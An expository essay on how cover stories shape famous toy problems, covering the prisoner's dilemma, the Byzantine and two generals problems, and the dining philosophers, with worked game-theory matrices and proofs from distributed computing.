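# Stories told about toy problems and their effect on research

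## What a toy problem is and what a story adds to it

A toy problem is a small, simplified problem that researchers study for what it shows about a larger class of problems. Computer scientists, economists and mathematicians use toy problems to teach a technique, compare methods, or study one difficulty in isolation. To work out how the programs on a computer should share a printer, for example, a researcher can start with two programs and one printer and ignore the rest of the machine. Philosophers of science use the related term "toy model". In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) describe such models as highly idealized and extremely simple, and argue that their purpose is to give individual scientists understanding.

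A few toy problems became famous together with a story. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two robbers separately, and each must decide whether to confess. The Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors, try to agree on a battle plan by messenger. The dining philosophers have too few forks to all eat at once. In the stable marriage problem, a matchmaker pairs men and women so that no man and woman prefer each other to their own partners. In the tragedy of the commons, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each keeps adding cattle. Most researchers who work on these problems are interested in what the stories stand for. The generals and philosophers represent parts of computer systems, and the men and women represent any two groups whose members have preferences about each other, such as students and colleges.

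### Structure, story and label

The story of the dining philosophers is easy to separate from its mathematics. Lamport (2021) retells the story in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*. Five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating. Their spaghetti is so hard to eat that each of them needs two forks. Only one fork lies between each pair of neighbours, so two neighbours can never eat at the same time. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who invented the problem, later stated it with almost none of the story. In his *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, any number of philosophers are placed at the points of a graph (a set of points, some of which are connected by lines), and two philosophers may not eat simultaneously if a line connects their points. Replacing "philosopher" with "process" and "eat" with "use the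 shared resource" removes the rest of the story.

The *formal structure* of a toy problem is the part that a person can state without the story, namely the players or processes, their options, the rules and the outcomes. The *cover story* is the concrete situation used to present that structure, here the round table, the forks and the spaghetti. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, make much the same distinction between "game structure" and "model narrative", and hold that a model of an economic situation needs both.

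A *label* is a name for a problem, its players or its options that does not change the formal structure. Dijkstra (1987), in *Twenty-eight years*, recalls that he set a problem in an examination as "The Dining Quintuple" and that Tony Hoare, another computer scientist, later dubbed it "The Dining Philosophers". The new name made the diners philosophers but left the structure of the problem unchanged.

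### One structure under two stories

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on a firearms charge.

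Game theorists write the same situation as a matrix. Each of the two players, Row and Column, can *cooperate* (here, stay silent) or *defect* (confess). These labels are conventional, and "cooperate" means cooperating with the other prisoner, not with the police. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
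| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

R is the "reward" for cooperating together, P the "punishment" for defecting together, T the "temptation" that goes to a lone defector, and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any game with this matrix is a prisoner's dilemma if

T > R > P > S.

The condition that defines the prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes for each player but does not specify how much better one is than the next. It does not involve police, guilt or cells.

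The encyclopedia follows the robbers with a second story, in which Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap than none. Each decides whether to keep their own cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and the values add up. If both keep, each has 1. If both give, each has 2. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3.

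| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

So T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the condition holds. Giving corresponds to cooperating and keeping to defecting. Problems like these, which have the same formal structure but different cover stories, are called *isomorphic problems*.

Bill can work out what to do one column at a time. If Rose gives, he gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping always leaves him better off by 1, because his own cap is worth 1 to him whatever Rose does. Keeping is therefore his *dominant option*, one that is better for a player whatever the others do. To work this out, Bill has to know his own payoffs, but he need not guess what Rose will do, trust her, or believe that she is rational. Rose's payoffs mirror his, so she keeps too.

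Bill and Rose end with 1 each, when a swap would have given them 2 each, because each player controls only the smaller part of their own payoff. A player who gives away a cap loses 1, and the other person gains 2. Bill keeps his cap to save 1, and Rose, by the same reasoning, keeps the cap that would have been worth 2 to him. Neither has miscalculated, but they can't bring about the swap alone.

That last fact makes the outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both keep, either player would fall from 1 to 0 by giving instead. No other cell of the matrix is a Nash equilibrium. When both give, either can rise from 2 to 3 by keeping, and when only one gives, that player can rise from 0 to 1 by keeping.

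Stories that feel alike may still differ in structure. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer use the game of chicken as an example: two drivers race towards each other, the first to swerve is humiliated, and if neither swerves they may both die. Here too each player can be mild or tough and would most like to be tough against a mild opponent. But a head-on collision is worse than humiliation, so the two lowest payoffs change places and the order becomes T > R > S > P. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do, so neither option is dominant and the argument about Bill and Rose no longer applies.

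In the robbers' story, defecting means handing a partner over to the prosecutor, but it also means admitting to a robbery, and many readers will feel that two bank robbers don't deserve to get off lightly together. In the caps story, defecting means keeping one's own property, which hardly anyone would call treachery until Bill keeps his blue cap and also walks away with Rose's red one. A reader who finds defecting more reasonable in one story than in the other is responding to something outside the matrix, because T > R > P > S holds in both.

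The stories also suggest different morals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that the prisoners' story illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. It also describes a slightly different reading of the game as a choice between selfishness and altruism, which led the philosopher David Gauthier and others to look to the game for something important about morality. The story about the caps suggests a lesson about economics, since any market that helps people make mutually beneficial exchanges would seem to need some way of overcoming or avoiding the dilemma.

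The caps also bring in an *added assumption*, which is something readers take from the cover story that the formal structure does not contain. A swap gives each cap to the person who values it more, so a reader will naturally conclude that mutual cooperation is the best the pair can do. This is always true for caps. If a player's own cap is worth V and the other's cap is worth kV, with k greater than 1, then P = V, R = kV, S = 0 and T = V + kV, so T + S equals R + P. Since R is larger than P, R is also larger than the average of T and S.

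The condition T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual cooperation is the best result available to the two players. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, read as amounts and not merely as ranks, two players who both cooperate get 3 each. If each tosses a coin to decide instead, the four outcomes are equally likely and each player can expect (10 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.5. This game is a prisoner's dilemma by the definition above, but some writers exclude such games by adding the requirement R ≥ ½(T + S). Someone who had learned the game from the caps would have no reason to notice that the requirement was missing.

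### Where the five stories came from

A theorist may work out an interesting-looking matrix and then invent a situation to fit it, or start from a situation and simplify it, as Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer show with the stag hunt. Rousseau described a party of hunters who can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, though any of them will run off if a hare comes within reach. A textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole reduces the party to two hunters who choose at the same moment, and counts only the prey, so neither hunter has to think about his reputation at the next hunt. Fudenberg and Tirole say they are filling in a few details, but Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer object, fairly, that some of these changes go much further.

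When a plain version of a problem came first, a reader can compare it with the story to see what the story added. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), for example, retells a problem that the three had already published without generals. The table gives the plain version and the story for each of the five problems.

| Problem | Plain version | Who added the story | When | Audience |
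|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play 100 times at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in early 1950 | Albert Tucker, mathematician | 1950 | Psychologists at Stanford |
| Byzantine generals | Agreement among processors, some of them faulty (1980) | Lamport and colleagues | 1982 | Computer scientists |
| Dining philosophers | Mutual exclusion: keeping two processes from using the same thing at once | Edsger Dijkstra; the present name is Tony Hoare's | 1965 | Students sitting an examination |
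| Stable marriage | Assigning applicants to colleges | David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, mathematicians, who treated both in one paper | 1962 | Readers of the *American Mathematical Monthly* |
| Tragedy of the commons | Overfishing in waters open to everyone (H. Scott Gordon, economist, 1954) | Garrett Hardin, biologist, who took the cattle from William Forster Lloyd's lectures of 1833 | 1968 | Readers of *Science* |

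The commons doesn't fit the columns well because its story came before its plain version. Lloyd wrote about grazing cattle more than a century before Gordon wrote about fish, and Hardin then made Lloyd's story famous.

The date for the prisoners is the date of the story, not of the name "prisoner's dilemma". Many writers credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that its earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The original handout for Tucker's talk did not have the phrase. Tucker told the story to make Flood and Dresher's game more accessible to non-mathematicians.

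### Two questions about every story

*Uptake* is how far other researchers notice, cite, teach and build on a problem. The prisoner's dilemma has had a great deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a count of more than a thousand articles in the 1960s and 1970s, and a Google Scholar search that returned 62,000 results in 2025. We can't tell from these totals whether the story increased uptake, because we can't compare them with what would have happened without it. The story did not set off a rush at the time, and in the early 1950s none of Tucker, Nash, Flood, Dresher and Raiffa hurried to publicize the game.

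A respected colleague's recommendation can also draw researchers to a problem, as a good story might. Dijkstra published a paper on self-stabilization, the ability of a system to return to correct behaviour from any state in which a fault has left it. Lamport regards its algorithms as Dijkstra's most brilliant work. But Dijkstra gave readers very little reason to care about the problem, and the paper was almost forgotten until 1983, when Lamport praised it in an invited talk and other researchers took it up.

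To find out whether the story changed what people took the problem to be, somebody has to learn what readers, students and authors assume and check it against the formal structure, as with the caps and the coin tosses, because citation counts don't show this.

The same story can draw attention to a problem and mislead people about it. Lamport says that presenting the agreement problem through traitorous generals "worked quite well" as a way of getting it known. But the abstract by Lamport and colleagues opens with malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system, and a broken component has no motives. A reader who has met only the generals might suppose that the problem arises only when somebody means harm. If many readers suppose so, the story publicized the problem but changed how they understand it. A story could also fail to spread and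 still mislead the few people who hear it.

A story that changes how people understand a problem may also improve their understanding. Someone who first learns the prisoner's dilemma as a trade in caps may be more likely than someone who learned it as a story about bank robbers to recognize it when two strangers have to exchange goods by post with no guarantee on either side.

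## The Byzantine generals: a story chosen to win attention

Leslie Lamport invented the story of the Byzantine generals to make a problem popular, and he has explained how and why. He, Marshall Pease and Robert Shostak had already published the same problem without the story, as one of agreement among processors, so a reader can compare the two papers.

### Why Lamport chose generals

In his notes on his own publications, Lamport complains that the dining philosophers problem "received much more attention than it deserves" because Dijkstra posed it as a cute problem about people at a table. Lamport says the readers/writers problem illustrates the same principles and has much more practical importance, yet theorists have probably paid it less attention. In that problem, many programs may read a shared file at once, but a program that writes to the file must have it alone. Lamport thought the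 agreement problem was very important, and he concluded from the success of the dining philosophers that the best way to attract attention to a problem is to tell a story about it.

Lamport took the generals from an existing puzzle, which he knew as the Chinese Generals Problem, and made some of them traitors. He wanted a nationality that would offend nobody. Albania was then a closed society, so he first called his paper "The Albanian Generals Problem", thinking no Albanians would be around to object. Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived outside Albania, and Lamport then thought of the Byzantines. He says he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem its new name, but a new paper needed new results as well.

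These are recollections, and Lamport (2017), in *My Writings*, warns that his notes give "only a subjective view based on my unreliable memory". The printed paper supports him on one point, since Lamport and colleagues call one of the two groups of generals compared in a proof "Albanian generals". Lamport expected the work to need help finding readers, but he can hardly have turned to a story because the plain version had failed to find them, since the journal received the manuscript in April 1980, the same month the plain paper came out.

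The name caught on before the paper was in print. Danny Dolev published an article called "The Byzantine generals strike again" in January 1982, six months ahead of the paper that introduced the generals. Dolev et al. (1982) list three terms for the kind of agreement they study: Byzantine Agreement, unanimity, and interactive consistency, which was the term in the plain paper. "Byzantine" prevailed, and university teachers still present the problem through loyal and traitorous generals, as Blanton (2026) does in course slides on distributed systems. But the plain paper received the 2005 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing. The people who awarded it clearly thought the problem important without the generals, though more than twenty years of fame under the other name may have helped it win.

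### The two generals

Lamport borrowed a puzzle that most writers now call the two generals' problem. Two generals will win a battle only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers who may never arrive. One general sends word to attack at dawn, but he won't attack until he knows the message got through. The other general sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it got through. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he again doesn't know whether his message got through.

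No number of messages removes the doubt. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. The generals always act together, so the other must also attack either way. They could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

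The first printed version of the problem seems to have been about gangsters. Eralp Akkoyunlu, Kattamuri Ekanadham and Richard Huber presented "Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications" at a symposium on operating systems in 1975. According to a reader's comment on a blog post by iang (2004), the paper ends with two groups of gangsters trying to agree on a plan, and it doesn't name the problem. The paper is mainly about how separate programs should exchange messages, according to Jalan's summary. Jim Gray's lecture notes, *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978), are usually credited with turning the gangsters into generals.

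People confuse the two stories because both have generals and messengers. *The Two Generals' Problem*, a page of notes on the web, credits the 1975 paper with the first formulation and adds that Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the problem later, but those three described a different problem. In the two generals' problem, both generals are loyal and the messengers are unreliable, whereas in the Byzantine problem every message arrives and some of the generals are unreliable. The first problem has no solution, while the second has one if there are enough generals. Lamport and colleagues note in a footnote that their problem is trivial for two generals, since the only lieutenant can obey whatever order he hears.

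### What the second paper added

The plain paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), grew out of the design of SIFT, a computer for controlling aircraft that was meant to keep working when some of its processors failed. According to the paper, the designers had naively assumed that simple majority voting would handle clocks, sensor readings and diagnostic test results. They gradually realized that it would not. In his note on the paper, Lamport says that people working on SIFT had formulated the problem before he joined them, and that he often gets unfair credit for inventing it. He also says that it was generally believed at the time that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

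The plain version of the problem, in "Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults" (1980), has a set of processors, each with a private value such as a clock time. The working processors must all arrive at the same list of values, and the list must be correct for every working processor. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) concentrates on one entry of that list, where one commander sends one order. The generals can recover the full list by taking turns as commander.

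| | 1980, processors | 1982, generals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number needed to cope with m faults | 3m + 1, with a full proof | The same; relies on the 1980 proof for the case of three |
| Method for 3m + 1 or more | Yes | Yes, with a simpler description |
| Messages that nobody can falsify | Any number of faults | The same |
| Approximate agreement | A question for later | Needs 3m + 1 as well |
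| Networks with missing links | A question for later | Methods for both kinds of message |
| Building it in a real computer | Brief remarks | A section on each assumption |

Lamport lists the simpler method, the networks and the practical discussion as the new parts. He leaves out approximate agreement, which is a real result. Three generals cannot solve the problem even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If they could, a commander could order an attack at 1:00 to mean "attack" and one at 2:00 to mean "retreat". With one extra exchange between the lieutenants, the three would then reach exact agreement, which is impossible.

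The results on missing links depend on whether a traitor can falsify a message that he passes on. If he can, the 1982 method needs so many separate routes between generals that, with only 3m + 1 generals and m traitors, every general must have a direct link to every other. If he can't, the loyal generals only need to be able to reach one another through loyal generals. This is a respectable amount of new mathematics for a paper that Lamport says he wrote mainly to give the problem a name.

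### Why three generals cannot agree

A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Any of the n generals may be a traitor, including the commander. Two conditions must hold:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys his order.

"IC" stands for interactive consistency, the term from 1980. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. Lieutenants who always retreat satisfy IC1, and lieutenants who do whatever the commander tells them satisfy IC2.

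The generals first communicate by what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone can tell when an expected message is missing. The sender controls the contents, so a traitor can lie about anything, including what another general told him.

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The table shows three possible situations.

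| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he said retreat" | | Lieutenant 1 attacks (IC2) |
| Lieutenant 1 | | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he said attack" | Lieutenant 2 retreats (IC2) |
| Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he said retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he said attack" | Both do the same (IC1) |

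When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears exactly what he would hear if Lieutenant 2 were the traitor. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he must attack in both. Lieutenant 2 hears exactly what he would hear if Lieutenant 1 were lying about a loyal commander's order, so he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks IC1.

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible arguments for false results. The 1980 paper contains the rigorous proof, which also shows that the lieutenants could not settle the matter with more rounds of messages, because the faulty party can keep sending each of the other two whatever fits the innocent explanation.

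The same argument covers larger armies. Suppose some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of m generals. If one of the three were a traitor, that general would play only m of the parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Any solution therefore needs at least 3m + 1 generals: four for one traitor, seven for two.

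### Four generals, and signatures

With a commander and three lieutenants, one traitor is manageable. The method has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, he retreats.

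Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 gets "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 2, and could get anything from Lieutenant 3. He has a majority for attack, so he attacks, and so does Lieutenant 2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants are all loyal and report honestly, so they end up with the same three orders and all attack, including Lieutenant 3, who was told to retreat. With only two lieutenants, each would have two reports, and a lieutenant with one "attack" and one "retreat" would have no majority to follow.

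With more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to pass on what others told them they had heard, and the method takes m + 1 rounds for m traitors. Four generals send 3 + 6 = 9 messages to cope with one traitor, and seven send 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 to cope with two. Lamport and colleagues admit that their solutions require many rounds and messages, and cite a proof by Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch that no solution can always finish in fewer than m + 1 rounds.

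Signed messages change the result by letting three generals cope with one traitor. Suppose that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. A traitorous commander who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other is caught when the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both lieutenants then apply the same rule, such as "retreat if in doubt", to the same pair of orders, and so do the same thing. If a lieutenant is the traitor instead, he cannot produce a signed order that the commander never gave. The method extends to any number of generals and traitors.

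### What each part of the story stands for

Lamport and colleagues translate most of the story themselves near the end of their paper.

| Story | Computer system |
|---|---|
| Commander | The unit that supplies an input, such as a clock, sensor or radar site |
| Lieutenants | Processors that all compute the same thing from that input |
| Order | The input value |
| Loyal | Working correctly |
| Traitor | Faulty in any way at all |
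| Messenger | The communication line between two units |
| Oral message | An ordinary message between computers |
| Signed message | A message with an added check value that shows who produced it |
| Retreating when in doubt | A default value |

The besieged city and its defenders give the generals a reason to need a common plan. They play no further part in the story and don't represent anything in a computer system.

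The story also makes one assumption look easier to satisfy than it is. It seems natural that a general would notice when an expected messenger doesn't come. A processor can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time, which requires a known limit on how long messages take and clocks that agree closely. Because clocks drift, the processors must keep resynchronizing them even when some processors are faulty, and Lamport and colleagues say that this is as hard as the generals' problem itself.

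### Traitors and broken sensors

The formal problem does not specify why a general is disloyal. A traitor may do anything, including what a broken machine does. For example, a faulty sensor may put a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The sensor then behaves like the traitorous commander in the table of three generals, without any intent to deceive. Even a working clock can give two processors different times if they read it while it is changing.

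A designer who can't predict how a part will fail needs a guarantee that holds for every kind of failure. Imagining a clever enemy is a good way to look for the worst kind, and a method that works against the cleverest traitor also works when a sensor breaks. Someone who takes the malice literally will still get the 3m + 1 bound right, but may wrongly suppose that a system with no enemies is safe from the problem, or misjudge the resources needed to solve it.

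Lamport's note on the 1980 paper is some evidence that people misjudged how much computation its digital signatures need. He says there that the signatures "are a metaphor". In most machines they have to be secure only against random failure, and he gives a simple way to achieve this in the 1982 paper. A processor keeps a secret odd number, multiplies each message by it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a power of two. If the secret number is 3 and the power of two is 16, the signature for message 5 is 15. Other processors can check this with a companion number, 11, because 15 × 11 = 165, which leaves 5 when divided by 16. An intelligent enemy who saw the 5 and the 15 could soon work out the 3 and forge anything. A broken chip would produce the right signature only by chance, which is very unlikely if the power of two is large enough.

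According to Lamport, this point "seems to have escaped most people". They assume that signatures mean expensive cryptography, rule them out, and build systems with 3m + 1 processors when 2m + 1 would do. (The methods with signatures work for any number of processors. The figure of 2m + 1 presumably reflects the fact that a system that votes on its results also needs most of its processors to be working.)

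If Lamport is right, this misreading has cost people money, but it is hard to blame on the story of the generals alone. The 1980 paper calls the check values "authenticators", and the talk of signing came in with the generals, which suggests the story contributed. But Pease and colleagues had already suggested cryptographic methods in their abstract. They had also described faulty processors in terms of malice before the story introduced traitors, writing of processors that "lie" and of one that defeats the others by "prevaricating in just the right way". Both papers also state that random faults need only simple signatures, so anyone who read to the end would have seen the correction.

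Engineers may have had other reasons for avoiding signatures. In *The real Byzantine Generals*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2004) write that cryptography is not a useful solution in actual systems, a fact they consider underappreciated. They also report a common belief that the problem is a myth. They suggest this belief may come from the way earlier papers described components as if they were people. Readers who know that circuits can't be traitors might dismiss the whole problem as fanciful. To counter this, they explain how such faults arise in electrical signals and describe real cases. In later slides, Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault without any characters, as one that "presents different symptoms to different observers", and adds that "Byzantine" does not mean "bizarre".

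The Paper Trail's blog post *Barbara Liskov's Turing Award, and Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2009) describes the opposite mistake, in which people often equate Byzantine failures with attacks, although many come from programming errors. As an example, it describes how a single wrong bit in a message spread through Amazon's storage service and stopped it for hours. But many readers have understood the story. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) introduces the generals as a way to talk about "malfunctioning processes" and does not mention an attacker.

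The evidence that the word "traitor" misled many people is thin. None of these writers counted or questioned readers. They were experts with reason to be annoyed, and they reported their impressions that some readers thought the problem was only about enemies and others thought it was not real.

Aircraft engineers were slow to take up the problem, though the story may not be the reason. A synopsis on the website RVS suggests that practitioners did not take Byzantine faults seriously at first partly because the solutions use so many processors and so much computing time. It also mentions a series of such faults that almost led to the grounding of a major type of airliner. In 1997 John Morgan, who had worked at Boeing, told Lamport that he had come across the work in 1986, and that Boeing's designers of passenger planes knew about the problem as a result. He said that the company's people on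 military aircraft and the space station did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Driscoll (2021) still complained of designers who do not understand the problem, after an incident on an Airbus A330. He had correctly predicted that the recommended fixes would make the fault rarer without removing its cause.

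## The dining philosophers: how a story fixes which version is studied

The story of the dining philosophers brought the problem more attention than Lamport thought it deserved, and it also determined which version people studied. Programs can compete for printers, files and memory in many arrangements. In the best-known one, five identical competitors form a ring, and each always needs the same two resources.

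### The diners before they were philosophers

According to slides from BCS, the British professional body for computing, Dijkstra first set an exercise about computers competing for tape drives, and Hoare soon recast it as the dining philosophers. But when Dijkstra recalls the examination problem in *Twenty-eight years*, he doesn't mention tape drives, and the problem is already "The Dining Quintuple". Lamport reports the same title from EWD198, one of Dijkstra's numbered manuscripts. The problem was therefore probably about diners from the start.

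A question about tape drives would probably have had a different formal structure, because a computer that needs two drives can usually take any two that are free, while a diner can use only the two forks beside his own plate.

Hoare's name for the problem was in use within a few years. In Apt and Hoare's collection of tributes, *Edsger W. Dijkstra* (2021), Hoare recalls a 1971 seminar in Belfast where Dijkstra presented a paper on how to organize an operating system. One of the paper's examples is the "Five Dining Philosophers" problem.

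### How five philosophers get stuck

In that paper, *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, Dijkstra first gives each philosopher what he calls a very naive program. The philosopher thinks, picks up his left fork, then his right, eats, puts both down and starts again. If a fork is missing, he waits for it. If all five get hungry at once, each picks up his left fork and then waits for the right one, which his neighbour is holding and won't put down until after eating. Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace", and programmers now call it *deadlock*.

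Deadlock of this kind needs four conditions at once. Only one philosopher can use a fork at a time, a philosopher holds one fork while he waits for another, nobody can take a fork out of his hand, and the philosophers form a circle in which each waits for the next. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock.

Dijkstra's own solution never lets a philosopher hold just one fork. A hungry philosopher starts eating only when neither neighbour is eating, and otherwise waits without picking up a fork. A philosopher who finishes eating checks whether either neighbour can now start.

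This solution allows *starvation*, in which one philosopher waits forever while others go on eating. With the philosophers numbered 1 to 5 around the table, suppose philosopher 3 is hungry while philosopher 2 is eating. Philosopher 4 starts a meal before 2 finishes. Philosopher 2 then finishes, gets hungry again, and starts another meal before 4 finishes. If 2 and 4 continue this way, philosopher 3 never finds both his neighbours idle, even though every meal is short and philosophers 1 and 5 only think.

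In *A class of allocation strategies inducing bounded delays only*, Dijkstra concludes that a fair rule must sometimes keep a hungry person from the table even though his forks are free. His method gives each person who becomes hungry an allowance, the number of times others may still go ahead of him. Each time someone sits down, the allowances of those still waiting fall by one. Nobody may sit down unless this leaves the lowest allowance among those still waiting at 0 or more, the second lowest at 1 or more, the third lowest at 2 or more, and so on. An initial allowance of M − 2 is enough for M people, or three at a table of five. Philosophers 2 and 4 can then start three more meals between them while philosopher 3 waits, and after that he eats next.

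### Numbering the forks

The best-known way to prevent deadlock is to make a circular wait impossible. Each philosopher has the fork with his own number on his left and the next fork on his right, so philosopher 5 has fork 5 on his left and fork 1 on his right. Every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered of his two forks first, which is the left fork for philosophers 1 to 4 but the right fork for philosopher 5.

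Suppose all five get hungry at once, and philosophers 1 to 4 pick up forks 1 to 4. Philosopher 5 wants fork 1, which is taken, so he waits with empty hands. That leaves fork 5 on the table, so philosopher 4 picks it up and eats. When he puts his forks down, philosopher 3 gets fork 4 and eats, and then philosophers 2, 1 and 5 eat in turn.

Dijkstra's *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* gives an argument for any number of philosophers who share forks in any pattern. The forks are numbered, and each philosopher picks his up in increasing order. Suppose a philosopher waits forever for fork p. The neighbour who holds p must also be stuck, or he would eat and put it down, so he must be waiting for some fork q > p. Whoever holds q must be waiting for a higher-numbered fork, and so on. This cannot continue because there are only finitely many forks, so no philosopher waits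 forever. The same ordering rules out a circle of philosophers waiting for one another.

Dijkstra called this trick ugly because the numbering is arbitrary. He would accept it only if the philosophers spent so little time eating that they rarely had to wait. Otherwise it can perform badly, as in the example, where the five philosophers eat one after another although two could eat at once.

### Identical philosophers

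The numbering makes philosopher 5 behave differently from the others. In 1965 Dijkstra had required solutions to the simpler problem of mutual exclusion, in which only one process at a time may do some piece of work, to treat all processes alike. Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), asked whether the dining philosophers problem could be solved under such a rule. They required all the philosophers to run the same program from the same starting state, all the forks to start in the same state, and the philosophers to share information only with their neighbours.

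No deterministic program can guarantee that anyone eats under these conditions. Suppose the philosophers take turns around the table, one step each. They start in the same state, and each does the same thing in the same surroundings, so they are in the same state again after every round. If one of them started to eat, all five would be eating by the end of the round. There aren't enough forks for that, so nobody ever eats.

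Lehmann and Rabin escape the difficulty by giving each philosopher a coin:

1. Toss the coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, and pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, pick it up and eat. If not, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

Without the coin, five philosophers moving in step could pick up their left forks, find the right ones taken, put the left ones down and repeat this forever. With the coin, all five choose the same side with a probability of only 2/32, or 1 in 16. Otherwise two neighbours choose the same fork, which leaves another fork that is nobody's first choice, and the first philosopher who reaches for it as his second fork can pick it up. The full proof is harder, because philosophers may toss at different times and work at very different speeds, but it shows that somebody eventually eats with probability 1. A philosopher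 could still starve, so Lehmann and Rabin add a version in which philosophers give way to hungry neighbours who have waited longer.

The round table suited the question of how to choose among identical machines, because no seat differs from any other. Here the narrow version of the problem helped researchers, because it made the difficulty of that choice easy to state and prove.

### What the round table leaves out

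Dijkstra knew that he had chosen a special case. In the Belfast paper he remarks that he could have posed the problem for 9 or 25 philosophers, and warns that real life can be more complicated. His example is THE, an operating system that his group had built in Eindhoven. Its processes drew pages of memory from a common pool, and some took and returned pages very often while others did so rarely. Checking after every return whether a waiting process could continue would have taken too much processor time, so the group had some of the processes that used the pool rarely wake the others. Dijkstra thought that a designer had to make such decisions and couldn't leave them to a mechanical method. The dining philosophers problem gives students no practice in making them, because the philosophers are all alike and no fork can replace another.

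The ring also makes deadlock look easier to prevent than it is. In *Distributed Arbitration*, Dijkstra and Scholten work out exactly when philosophers who pick up forks one at a time can deadlock, for any pattern of sharing. At a single round table, they can deadlock only if everyone reaches in the same direction first, so one left-handed philosopher among right-handed ones is enough to prevent it. If one person sits at two tables, a left-handed diner at one table doesn't prevent deadlock at the other. Numbering the forks still works there, but the left-handed trick that students learn works only for a ring.

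Waiting times also look better in a ring. Dijkstra and Scholten consider the case in which every philosopher shares a fork with every other, so only one can eat at a time. Even with the best order of picking up forks, the number of meals eaten by the time a hungry philosopher finishes his own, including his, can reach 6 with 4 philosophers, 30 with 8, and 270 with 16. At the round table of five with numbered forks, it is at most 6.

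In *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* (1984), the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra removed two of the story's restrictions. They place philosophers on any graph, with bottles on the lines between neighbours, and a thirsty philosopher may want only some of the bottles within his reach. His choice can change over time, as a program may need different files at different times. Neighbours can drink together unless they want the same bottle. The dining problem is the special case in which everyone always wants every bottle he can reach.

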